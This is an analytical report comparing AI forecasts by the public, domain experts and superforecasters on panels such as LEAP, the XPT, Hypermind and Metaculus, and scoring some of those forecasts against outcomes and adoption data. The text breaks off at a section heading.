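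Most of the 60 superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

Most of the 1,400 members of the public had already taken part in demanding projects, lasting several weeks, that the institute ran on CloudResearch Connect, an online survey platform. The institute later recruited more Republicans over 50 and more people with only a high-school education because it had too few of both. It weights the answers by age, gender, ethnicity, income, education and party to match the US population.

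Weighting can correct for a shortage of older Republicans in LEAP's public sample, but not for other ways that people who volunteer for weeks of forecasting differ from the public. These volunteers seem much more hopeful about AI than other Americans. In the eighth wave, 42% of LEAP's public sample expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Pew's 2024 figure for the same 20-year horizon was 17%. The two surveys may have offered different middle answers, but their results for experts were almost identical (57.5% and 56%), so wording probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Ordinary adults may therefore be further from the experts than LEAP's results suggest.

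### How participants make and explain their forecasts

A wave has five or six questions. For each question, participants see background information, any available past figures, and the rule the institute will use to decide the right answer. For most quantities, they give a median, which they think the true figure is as likely to be above as below, a 25th percentile, which they think it has a one-in-four chance of being below, and a 75th percentile, which they think it has a one-in-four chance of being above. They then explain their reasoning in writing.

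The institute pays experts about $167 a survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8, and offers prizes for accuracy. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29.

Prizes encourage honest answers only if the scoring rule rewards them. If x is someone's forecast for percentile q (written as a fraction) and y is the true figure, the penalty is

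q(y − x) if the forecast was too low, and (1 − q)(x − y) if it was too high.

For a 25th percentile, q is 0.25. A forecast that is 10 points too low receives a penalty of 2.5, and one that is 10 points too high receives 7.5. Raising the forecast slightly adds 0.75 per point to the penalty if the truth is lower and removes 0.25 per point if it is higher. The expected changes balance when the truth has a one in four chance of being lower, so participants do best by reporting what they believe.

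### The first three waves

Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 68 forecasts where one direction clearly meant more AI progress. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of them and more on 21%, with no clear difference on the remaining 9% (percentages are rounded). The table shows some of the medians.

| Forecast | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by 2030 | 50% | 75% |
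| US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2030 | 10% | 18% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving vehicles in 2030 | 12% | 20% |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs that come from AI discoveries, 2027 | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| The same share in 2040 | 15% | 25% |

The 71% figure makes the difference look more consistent than it is. The 68 forecasts come from 14 questions, because the researchers counted each date and percentile separately. The drug question appears nine times. With 1,400 members of the public, even a small difference can also be statistically significant.

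Comparing a randomly chosen expert with a randomly chosen member of the public gives a better sense of the size of the difference. On average, the share of pairs in which the expert predicts more progress is 16 percentage points larger than the share in which the member of the public does. If there are no ties, the expert's forecast would be higher in 58% of pairs and lower in 42%, so the two groups' forecasts overlap a great deal.

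Whether the public is behind also depends on whom it is compared with. The median superforecaster expected self-driving vehicles to provide 8% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, below the public's 12%. For the 2040 drug forecast, superforecasters said 45%, three times the public's figure and well above the experts'.

On the drug question, the public's median forecast was higher than the experts' for 2027 but lower for 2040. The public's medians imply growth of about 15% a year between those years, while the experts' imply about 24%. Exponential growth bias would produce a flatter forecast like the public's, but so would expecting regulators to approve new drugs slowly.

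Carelessness or poor forecasting doesn't seem to explain the public's answers. Murphy and colleagues split 832 members of the public into two halves by how accurate their earlier forecasts had been. The more accurate half expected less AI progress than the less accurate half on 28% of the forecasts and more on 22%, with no clear difference on the remaining 50%.

### The disputed question about 2030

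The public expected more progress than the experts on one of the broadest questions, which described three versions of the world at the end of 2030. In the slow version, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The public's average answer for the rapid version was 26%, compared with 23% for the experts. Murphy and colleagues originally reported both figures as probabilities.

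In December 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the question asked for an expected share of votes rather than a probability. Respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP's own panelists would choose each version in 2030 as the best match for the state of AI. That percentage can be very different from the chance that the version happens.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she expects is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. According to titotal, the institute scores the question by squared error, which would make 36% her best answer. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares, and neither rule would lead her to report the 23% that readers would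 want to know.

In titotal's view, many participants probably answered the simpler question about their own beliefs, and one superforecaster admitted doing so. The three scenario descriptions run to more than three pages, so the exact wording is easy to forget. If participants answered different questions, nobody can tell what the averages mean.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report to state that experts expect 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". According to a comment on the institute's launch post, it corrected the post too. Its staff defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, whereas a vote gives a result they can score. They also argued that the report's main findings didn't depend on this question. titotal accepted that the rest of the report could still be valid but suggested asking for the probability directly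 and adding a separate question that could be scored.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that the "slow" version assumes a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for a reliable household robot was in mid-2032. Calling this version slow may lead people to treat it as the minimum, and so to expect more progress than they otherwise would.

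These problems make the 3-point difference between the public and the experts weak evidence that the public expects faster progress. People with no clear view may split their answer evenly among three options, giving each 33%. If more members of the public did this, their average for "rapid" would rise even though they expected nothing unusual.

The eighth wave avoided part of the problem by asking for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. The median expert said 80%. This is a probability, but it still combines a belief about AI with a belief about how the panel will judge it.

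Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the institute's blog post about the fifth wave left out the full report's important qualifications about when AI will match superforecasters. Good Judgment maintains the list from which LEAP recruits its superforecasters, so it has an interest in their reputation.

### Eight-hour tasks

The eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included two questions about METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes four times out of five. Respondents forecast the longest horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026 and when a model would first reach eight hours. The last column below gives the doubling time that each group's date implies, counting from 3.1 hours in May 2026 to eight hours in the middle of the year named.

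| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Median year for eight hours | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 19 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 36 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 98 months |

The groups differed by at most half an hour on the near-term question but by up to nine years on the longer-term one. When the survey opened, the best horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was close to the other two groups' medians.

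The horizon has to double about 1.4 times (log₂(8 ÷ 3.1)) to grow from 3.1 hours to eight. If it doubles every four months, it will reach eight hours in five and a half months, in late October 2026. If it doubles every seven months, that will take nine and a half months, until late February 2027. Both dates are earlier than any group's median.

Most participants probably answered before the Mythos result, so it is fairer to start from the 1.5 hours they knew about. Eight hours is then 2.4 doublings away. Doubling every four months would reach it in February 2027, and doubling every seven months would reach it in September 2027. The superforecasters' median is close to the September date, and the public's is about ten years later.

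The public's date of 2037 is too late for exponential growth bias alone to explain. The public's median for the end of 2026 implies a gain of 1.5 hours in a little over eight months, and even linear growth at that rate would reach eight hours in spring 2029. People must have expected a sharp slowdown, or perhaps they interpreted the two questions differently. "Eight hours" may suggest a full day's work in an ordinary job, which is much harder for AI than a well-defined software task. The two medians can also come from different people, so it's possible that no participant held both views.

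A trend line is accurate only if growth continues at the same rate, and the forecasters had to judge whether it would. An expert who chose 2030 may have known the trend and expected it to weaken, for instance because gains from reinforcement learning would slow.

METR may not be able to promptly confirm that a model can do eight-hour tasks. A model with an 80% horizon of eight hours could have a 50% horizon of about 32 hours, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. A forecaster who expected METR to take a long time to build longer tasks therefore had a good reason to choose a later date.

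### Data centres and other close results

The public and experts made similar forecasts for the growth of computing infrastructure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts from late 2025 of the total capacity of the world's hyperscale data centres, which each draw at least 100 megawatts. The International Energy Agency had put this capacity at 36 gigawatts in 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2030 was 83 gigawatts among the public, 86 among superforecasters and 92 among experts, which implies growth of about 15%, 16% and 17% a year respectively.

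This is a counterexample to the claim that the public can't follow the growth of computing power, but the question was fairly easy. When growth is 17% a year, exponential growth bias causes only a small error. Someone who added 17% of the 2024 level every year would predict about 73 gigawatts, only a fifth below the experts' figure. The forecast was also for electric power rather than computation, and newer chips do more calculation per watt. A participant could therefore predict the gigawatts correctly without knowing that the compute used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year.

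In the same wave, the public gave a slightly earlier date than experts for when three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a value of at least $10 billion. The medians were 2031 for the public, 2032 for experts and 2033 for superforecasters. In the second wave, all three groups gave similar answers on whether AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem. The public tends to expect less of AI than experts do, but there are many exceptions, including at least one hard test of AI's abilities.

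### Harm and benefit

The public is more pessimistic than experts about AI's effect on the country, but it considers an AI-driven disaster less likely. In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, both groups and a group of superforecasters estimated the probability that an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 35% for the public, 62% for the experts and 70% for the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

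These answers may be compatible with the polls. The question covers sudden disasters, while people with a negative view of AI may be thinking of lost jobs or weaker friendships. In the eighth wave, two thirds of both the public and the experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. LEAP's members of the public also seem more hopeful than other Americans, so a typical adult might give a higher figure than 35%.

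Another explanation is that the public expects AI to have smaller effects, both good and bad. The tenth wave, which included forecasts of deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, offers some support for this. These diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly. The public also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but the pace of AI made less difference to its forecast than to the experts'. The same was true of the superforecasters, so this pattern isn't unique to the public.

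### The same questions about machine experience

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) put identical forecasting questions to specialists and the public, as LEAP did. In May 2024, they asked 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults when AI systems would have subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel from a point of view of their own.

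| Median probability that AI has subjective experience | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |

Other participants instead named the year in which the probability of AI having subjective experience would reach a given level. The median year for a 50% chance was 2050 among both the public and researchers. When Dreksler and colleagues combined the two versions of the question, they found no significant difference between the groups' median forecasts. However, the public's median probability that AI would never have subjective experience was 25%, compared with 10% for researchers.

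The public's figures in the table start above the specialists' and end below them, as with AI-discovered drugs. This pattern doesn't appear in the other version of the question, where the public's median year for a 90% chance was 2075, earlier than the researchers' 2100. However, participants could not answer "never" in that version.

Specialists have no obvious advantage in judging whether an AI feels anything, because knowing how to train a model doesn't settle the question. The survey may be more useful for explaining why the two groups disagree about AI's abilities. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books, but most researchers did not. Someone who holds the public's view and doubts that machines can feel would expect AI to fail at those jobs, however much its test scores improve.

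### Whether the gap has widened

Most of these comparisons come from a single date, but LEAP has asked one question twice, in the summer of 2025 and again nine months later. Participants estimated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a scale that the writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Participants assigned probabilities totaling 100% to levels 5 through 10, and the institute used these to calculate each person's average expected level.

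| Mean expected level | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |
| Gap between experts and public | 0.68 | 0.81 | +0.13 |
| Gap between superforecasters and public | 0.32 | 0.64 | +0.32 |

The public raised its expectations slightly, but the other two groups raised theirs more, so both gaps grew. The gap between superforecasters and the public doubled.

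Sampling error could explain much of the smaller change. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.9 in individual changes. Both times, 264 experts and superforecasters answered. If about 210 of them were experts and 50 were superforecasters, and 1,000 members of the public also answered twice, the 95% interval for the change in the gap between experts and the public would run from about 0 to 0.26. For superforecasters and the public, it would run from roughly 0.1 to 0.6. The gap between superforecasters and the public therefore probably widened, but the gap between experts and the public may not have.

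The scale makes the size of these changes hard to interpret. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from level 5 to level 6 raises a person's mean by 0.1, and so does moving them from level 9 to level 10. But the first person has become slightly less dismissive of AI, while the second sees a greater chance that it will transform human life. The levels are also roughly logarithmic. If each level stood for ten times the impact of the one below, the gap between experts and the public would have grown from a factor of 4.8 to 6.5.

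The scale also ranks AI's effects on society rather than its abilities, so a member of the public who had noticed every advance in AI since 2025 could still give the same answer if they expected slow adoption. No one can tell yet whether the experts' forecasts became more accurate.

Taking part in LEAP may also have changed its members' forecasts. By the eighth wave, they had spent months reading background material and past figures about AI that most adults never see. If this taught the public members anything, it should have brought their forecasts closer to the experts', but the gap did not shrink. The gap between experts and people who hadn't taken part may have grown more.

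The eight-hour question would be a better test if the institute asked it again in spring 2027. The public's date was seven years later than the experts' and nine years later than the superforecasters', and a second survey could show whether those gaps had grown. If METR had built long enough tasks by then, its results might also show which group was closest.

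## Forecasts scored against what happened

Most of LEAP's questions concern 2027 or later, so it is too early to tell who was right. Older forecasts can now be checked, and several organisers have published the scores. Forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 of AI test results were mostly too low, even those by specialists and superforecasters. Predictions of when AI would drive cars or replace doctors have more often been too early.

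### What forecasters expected in 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants, a mix of superforecasters and specialists, made predictions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The table below, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, shows how likely each group had considered four AI results that later occurred.

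| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Giving a 10% chance to something that then happens isn't necessarily a mistake, since one in ten such events should happen. Four such results are harder to attribute to bad luck. But the same advances in language models raised scores on all four, so anyone who failed to foresee those advances would have missed all of them. The table is therefore closer to evidence of one large surprise than of four separate ones.

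The forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. They may therefore have done better on AI partly because experts tend to expect rapid progress in their own fields.

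### The public, the specialists and a trend line

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

These scores may not show that the public understands AI less well, because the 38 questions also covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, hydrogen and carbon capture. Many concerned unlikely events that did not occur, so someone who gave high probabilities to several such disasters would have scored badly even with perfect forecasts about AI. The institute's summary does not give the public's score on the AI questions separately.

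Individual superforecasters and specialists did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These results cover all 38 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. On a test like MATH, where scores rose steeply, a forecast of no change would have been far too low.

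The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, cites a long-term study in which political experts' predictions were less accurate than crude statistical extrapolation. But it argues that AI might be easier to forecast than politics, because long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been remarkably regular. If that is right, someone with a good chart but no special knowledge could forecast AI progress about as well as a specialist. For a new test, however, there may be only one or two past results to extrapolate from.

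### A contest that MATH broke in its first year

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt had run into this problem a year before the XPT. In August 2021, his research group paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform where forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities. The forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four tests as of the end of June in each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes per test. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results.

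| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (classifying images altered to mislead the model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower than forecast |

The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters predicted it would rise by about 6 points in a year, but it rose by 43. They also predicted a score of a little over 50% for 2025, which Steinhardt at first found surprisingly high. Models reached that level three years early.

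The size of the MATH error depends on chance timing. Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the day the forecasts fell due. If Google had published it a day later, the best score would still have been around 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high instead of far too low, even though the technology would have been the same.

Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter, which may have made them look more certain than they were. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider range would have included the MMLU result, but that the MATH result would very likely still have been beyond his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. The score models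 reached in June 2022 was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

He suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. He had no recorded forecasts to prove it, but at least one person had told his group that MATH was a pointless test because it was so far beyond what models could do.

Forecasts for the next year were better. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, which he scored in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). His MATH forecast was slightly too high, with the actual result of 69.6% at his 41st percentile, and his MMLU forecast was slightly too low, with the result at his 66th. Metaculus forecasters did marginally better than he did, but the MMLU result was again far outside the range that Hypermind's forecasters predicted.

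He also checked his reasoning. He had correctly expected larger models to help, but even as a specialist who ran a research group in the field, he had overlooked that developers would also use extra compute to train them on more data.

The XPT did not ask about 2023, so its forecasts can't be included directly in the same ranking. But in the first round, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of MATH scores above 55% in 2024, and models passed that level a year early. Many of those forecasts were made before Minerva or just after it, and the superforecasters raised their figures in the final round. The AI specialists forecast higher scores from the start. Steinhardt concluded that specialists can forecast well when they write down numbers and have an incentive to be right, but that their casual remarks had misled him. He acknowledges that those who volunteer a forecast may also be better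 informed.

### 421 people forecast 2025

A later survey drew on people who already expected AI to improve quickly. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to predict the state of AI a year later, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI worked with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to score the predictions.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
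|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is a human expert's result) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple jobs on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
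| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were close on most of the tests. The clearest miss was Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents guessed low partly because they assumed companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. The OSWorld forecasts are hard to judge because the test's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

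The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly because of news that came out while the survey was open. OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed a score of about 24%, twelve times the previous best. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, two thirds of respondents answered after that announcement. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, and the combined forecast happened to be almost exactly right.

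Forecasts of AI's consequences were worse. OpenAI had published risk ratings for its models in four areas, and the survey asked how likely each was to rise. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion. The three answers have an average Brier score of 0.26, where lower is better, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. These results show no forecasting skill, though three questions are too few to rule it out.

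The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. With year-end figures, the starting point would have been about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which from there would have taken it to $19.2 billion at most, but it grew 4.8-fold. Only 58% of the respondents who gave an 80% range for revenue captured the true figure, compared with between 70% and 87% on the five tests.

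AI Digest's respondents expected far more of AI than most researchers do. Half of them thought that by 2030 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models under human direction, gives 2047 as the median forecast for similar machines in the latest large survey of AI researchers. Three quarters of AI Digest's respondents saw more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most of those who had worked in or studied AI had done so for five years or less.

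The group underestimated revenue despite its optimism, but it overestimated public concern. The measure of concern was demanding, because it counted only people who name AI as the country's biggest problem. Hardly any Americans do, though polls find that about half are more concerned than excited about AI. People who worry a great deal about AI expected others to start ranking it as they do, but very few had done so a year later.

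### Early results for 2026

One of LEAP's questions was about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert forecast was that the best model would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level forecast for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute says the final figure for the question can't now be lower than that, so the median forecast for 2026 was at least 19 points too low.

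The improvement was smaller than it sounds. As a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, a score of 33% is consistent with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The forecasters also disagreed widely, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

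Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, has scored her own forecasts two years running. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that her 2025 forecasts were too high on nearly every test and far too low on revenue, which she had put at $17 billion. For 2026 she named two tasks in each of five fields, an easier one that she gave AI an 80% chance of managing by December and a harder one that she gave it a 20% chance of managing.

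Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by mid-August AI had completed a Pokémon game and solved every problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, both on the list of easier tasks. It rates the result on a harder task, getting new theorems into a leading journal, as ambiguous, because AI had proved theorems that might merit publication but perhaps hadn't written them up well enough to be accepted. According to the same piece, nobody had produced an example of AI planning a wedding for 100 guests on its own, and it was unclear whether AI could manage a child's birthday party.

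Cotra estimates that milestones are arriving 30–50% faster than she predicted in January. She made this estimate before the year was over and used two AI models to help with the scoring. She also picked tasks that were easy to specify, which suit AI. Planning a wedding is harder to specify because it involves months of dealing with caterers, photographers and guests who change their minds, and her low expectations for AI on that task have held up.

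### Predictions that came too early

Some well-known forecasts were too optimistic. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ them. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year.

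Both predictions depended on more than good test performance. Hospitals are slow to adopt even accurate medical AI, and radiologists do other work besides reading scans. A car that drives well on most roads can still fail at an unfamiliar junction. A 95% success rate, which would be excellent in a forecasting contest, is far too low for a car at pedestrian crossings.

Heads of AI companies have also given dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Musk predicted it for 2025 and then for 2026, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2026 that it was likely within a few years, possibly by 2027. Suleyman gave 12 to 18 months from February 2026 for human-level performance on most professional tasks, so that forecast falls due between February and August 2027. Only Musk's first date has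 clearly failed. The others may be hard to score when they fall due, because AGI has no agreed definition, and the people who made them have products to sell and money to raise.

### Why the dates on Metaculus have moved later

Metaculus asks its users when two kinds of general AI will arrive. The harder kind must pass a demanding Turing test, show expertise in many subjects and control a robot well enough to assemble a car from instructions. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* reported a median date of October 2031 for it, down from mid-2057 a year before. The median has since moved later. The table combines copies of two Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and *When will the first general AI system be devised*, with the site's list of questions from July 2026.

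| Date of the copy | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

A median forecast can move later merely because time passes, so a later median doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters have lost confidence in AI. In August 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by 9 January 2026, a 50% chance by 19 April 2027 and a 75% chance by 5 June 2030. Suppose January 2026 passes without it and nobody learns anything else. The first 25% of the probability is then ruled out, and the new median is the date by which the old forecast had reached 62.5%. If the probability between April 2027 and June 2030 is spread evenly, that date is in November 2028.

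The July 2026 median, August 2028, is a little earlier than this, so the change since the previous summer is about what waiting alone would produce. It isn't evidence that users think progress has slowed. The quarter of their forecast that fell before January 2026 didn't come true.

### Which forecasts get a score

Scored forecasts lean towards test results, because a test score is available within days of a model's release, while a question about employment may take a decade to settle. The XPT's open questions include the share of people in work or looking for it in rich countries, and the share of US output that comes from software and information services, both for 2030. Nobody knows yet whether forecasters overestimated these. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

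Researchers also tend to design new tests around what current models can't do, so scores start low and have room to rise. One reader of Steinhardt's results cited LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who had looked at the history of new tests, as well as the two or three results then available on MATH, might have considered a large jump more likely.

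People also remember some forecasts better than others, which adds to the imbalance. The MATH result has become a standard example of how badly people underestimate AI, and Steinhardt gave an invited talk about it, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022). Far fewer people cite the adversarial CIFAR-10 result from the same contest, where progress was slower than forecast. Sceptics are selective too, and cite examples such as the forecast about radiologists.

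Loosely worded predictions are the easiest to count as successes. The State of AI Report, which grades its own predictions every year, counted as correct its forecast that a Chinese lab would overtake the leading US labs on a major leaderboard. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had taken first place in one category, web development, which the report says is not overall supremacy. The report graded its prediction that opposition to data centres would sway the 2026 US elections as "partial" because it came out before the vote.

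Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the XPT, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted AI test scores about as accurately as those who expected them later. The group's accuracy on test scores therefore doesn't favour its median date of 2030, although the AI Futures Project remarks that, taken naively, it would suggest that date is on track.

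The scored forecasts suggest that experts have also been slow to see what AI can do. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of an AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad at 2.3%, and AI specialists put it at 8.6%. A member of the public who thought it impossible would have been only slightly further off. It is unknown whether the public has made larger errors about AI than specialists have, because none of these results compares the two groups' accuracy on AI questions alone.

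## Records of adoption, revenue and jobs

AI's effects on society depend on diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use, while test scores depend on the best model available. Someone could therefore have underestimated every AI test score since 2021 and still been right to expect little change in offices and hospitals. By mid-2026, many American workers used AI, and AI developers' revenue was growing several-fold a year. The clearest sign of an effect on employment was among young workers, and economists disagreed about its cause.

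### Why use can lag behind ability

AI's errors, and liability for them, slow its adoption. A model that gets 95% of cases right is good enough to draft letters, but a bank that is liable for every wrong decision will want a person to check each loan. Organisations also need time to retrain staff and rearrange work, as hospitals do before they use a new diagnostic tool widely. Most jobs also include tasks that AI can't do, so when AI speeds up the other tasks, work waits for people to finish these.

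In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured this pile-up among more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters in the same year may have been using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of adopting every type of tool.

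| Stage of the work | Output after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3× |

Comparing the 2.8× increase in commits with the 1.3× increase in releases slightly overstates the drop, because the two figures cover different tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate the effect on releases of agents that work on their own, because these agents can't release software directly. The 1.3× therefore covers only autocomplete and agents that work alongside a developer. Those tools increased commits 2.4×, so the drop is still large.

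The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues checked, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet. The data leave out software that companies build for themselves, where the gains could be larger.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a "weak link" model, in which human effort is a poor substitute for AI output and the reverse. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that neither can replace the other at all. For a single stage in which AI output A and human effort H carry equal weight (a simplification), the model gives

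output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If A and H both start at 1 and human effort stays there, doubling A raises output by 21%. Multiplying A by ten raises output by just under 26%, and no increase in A can raise it by as much as 26%. Output can rise further only if people do more reviewing and testing or AI takes over those tasks as well.

### How many firms use AI

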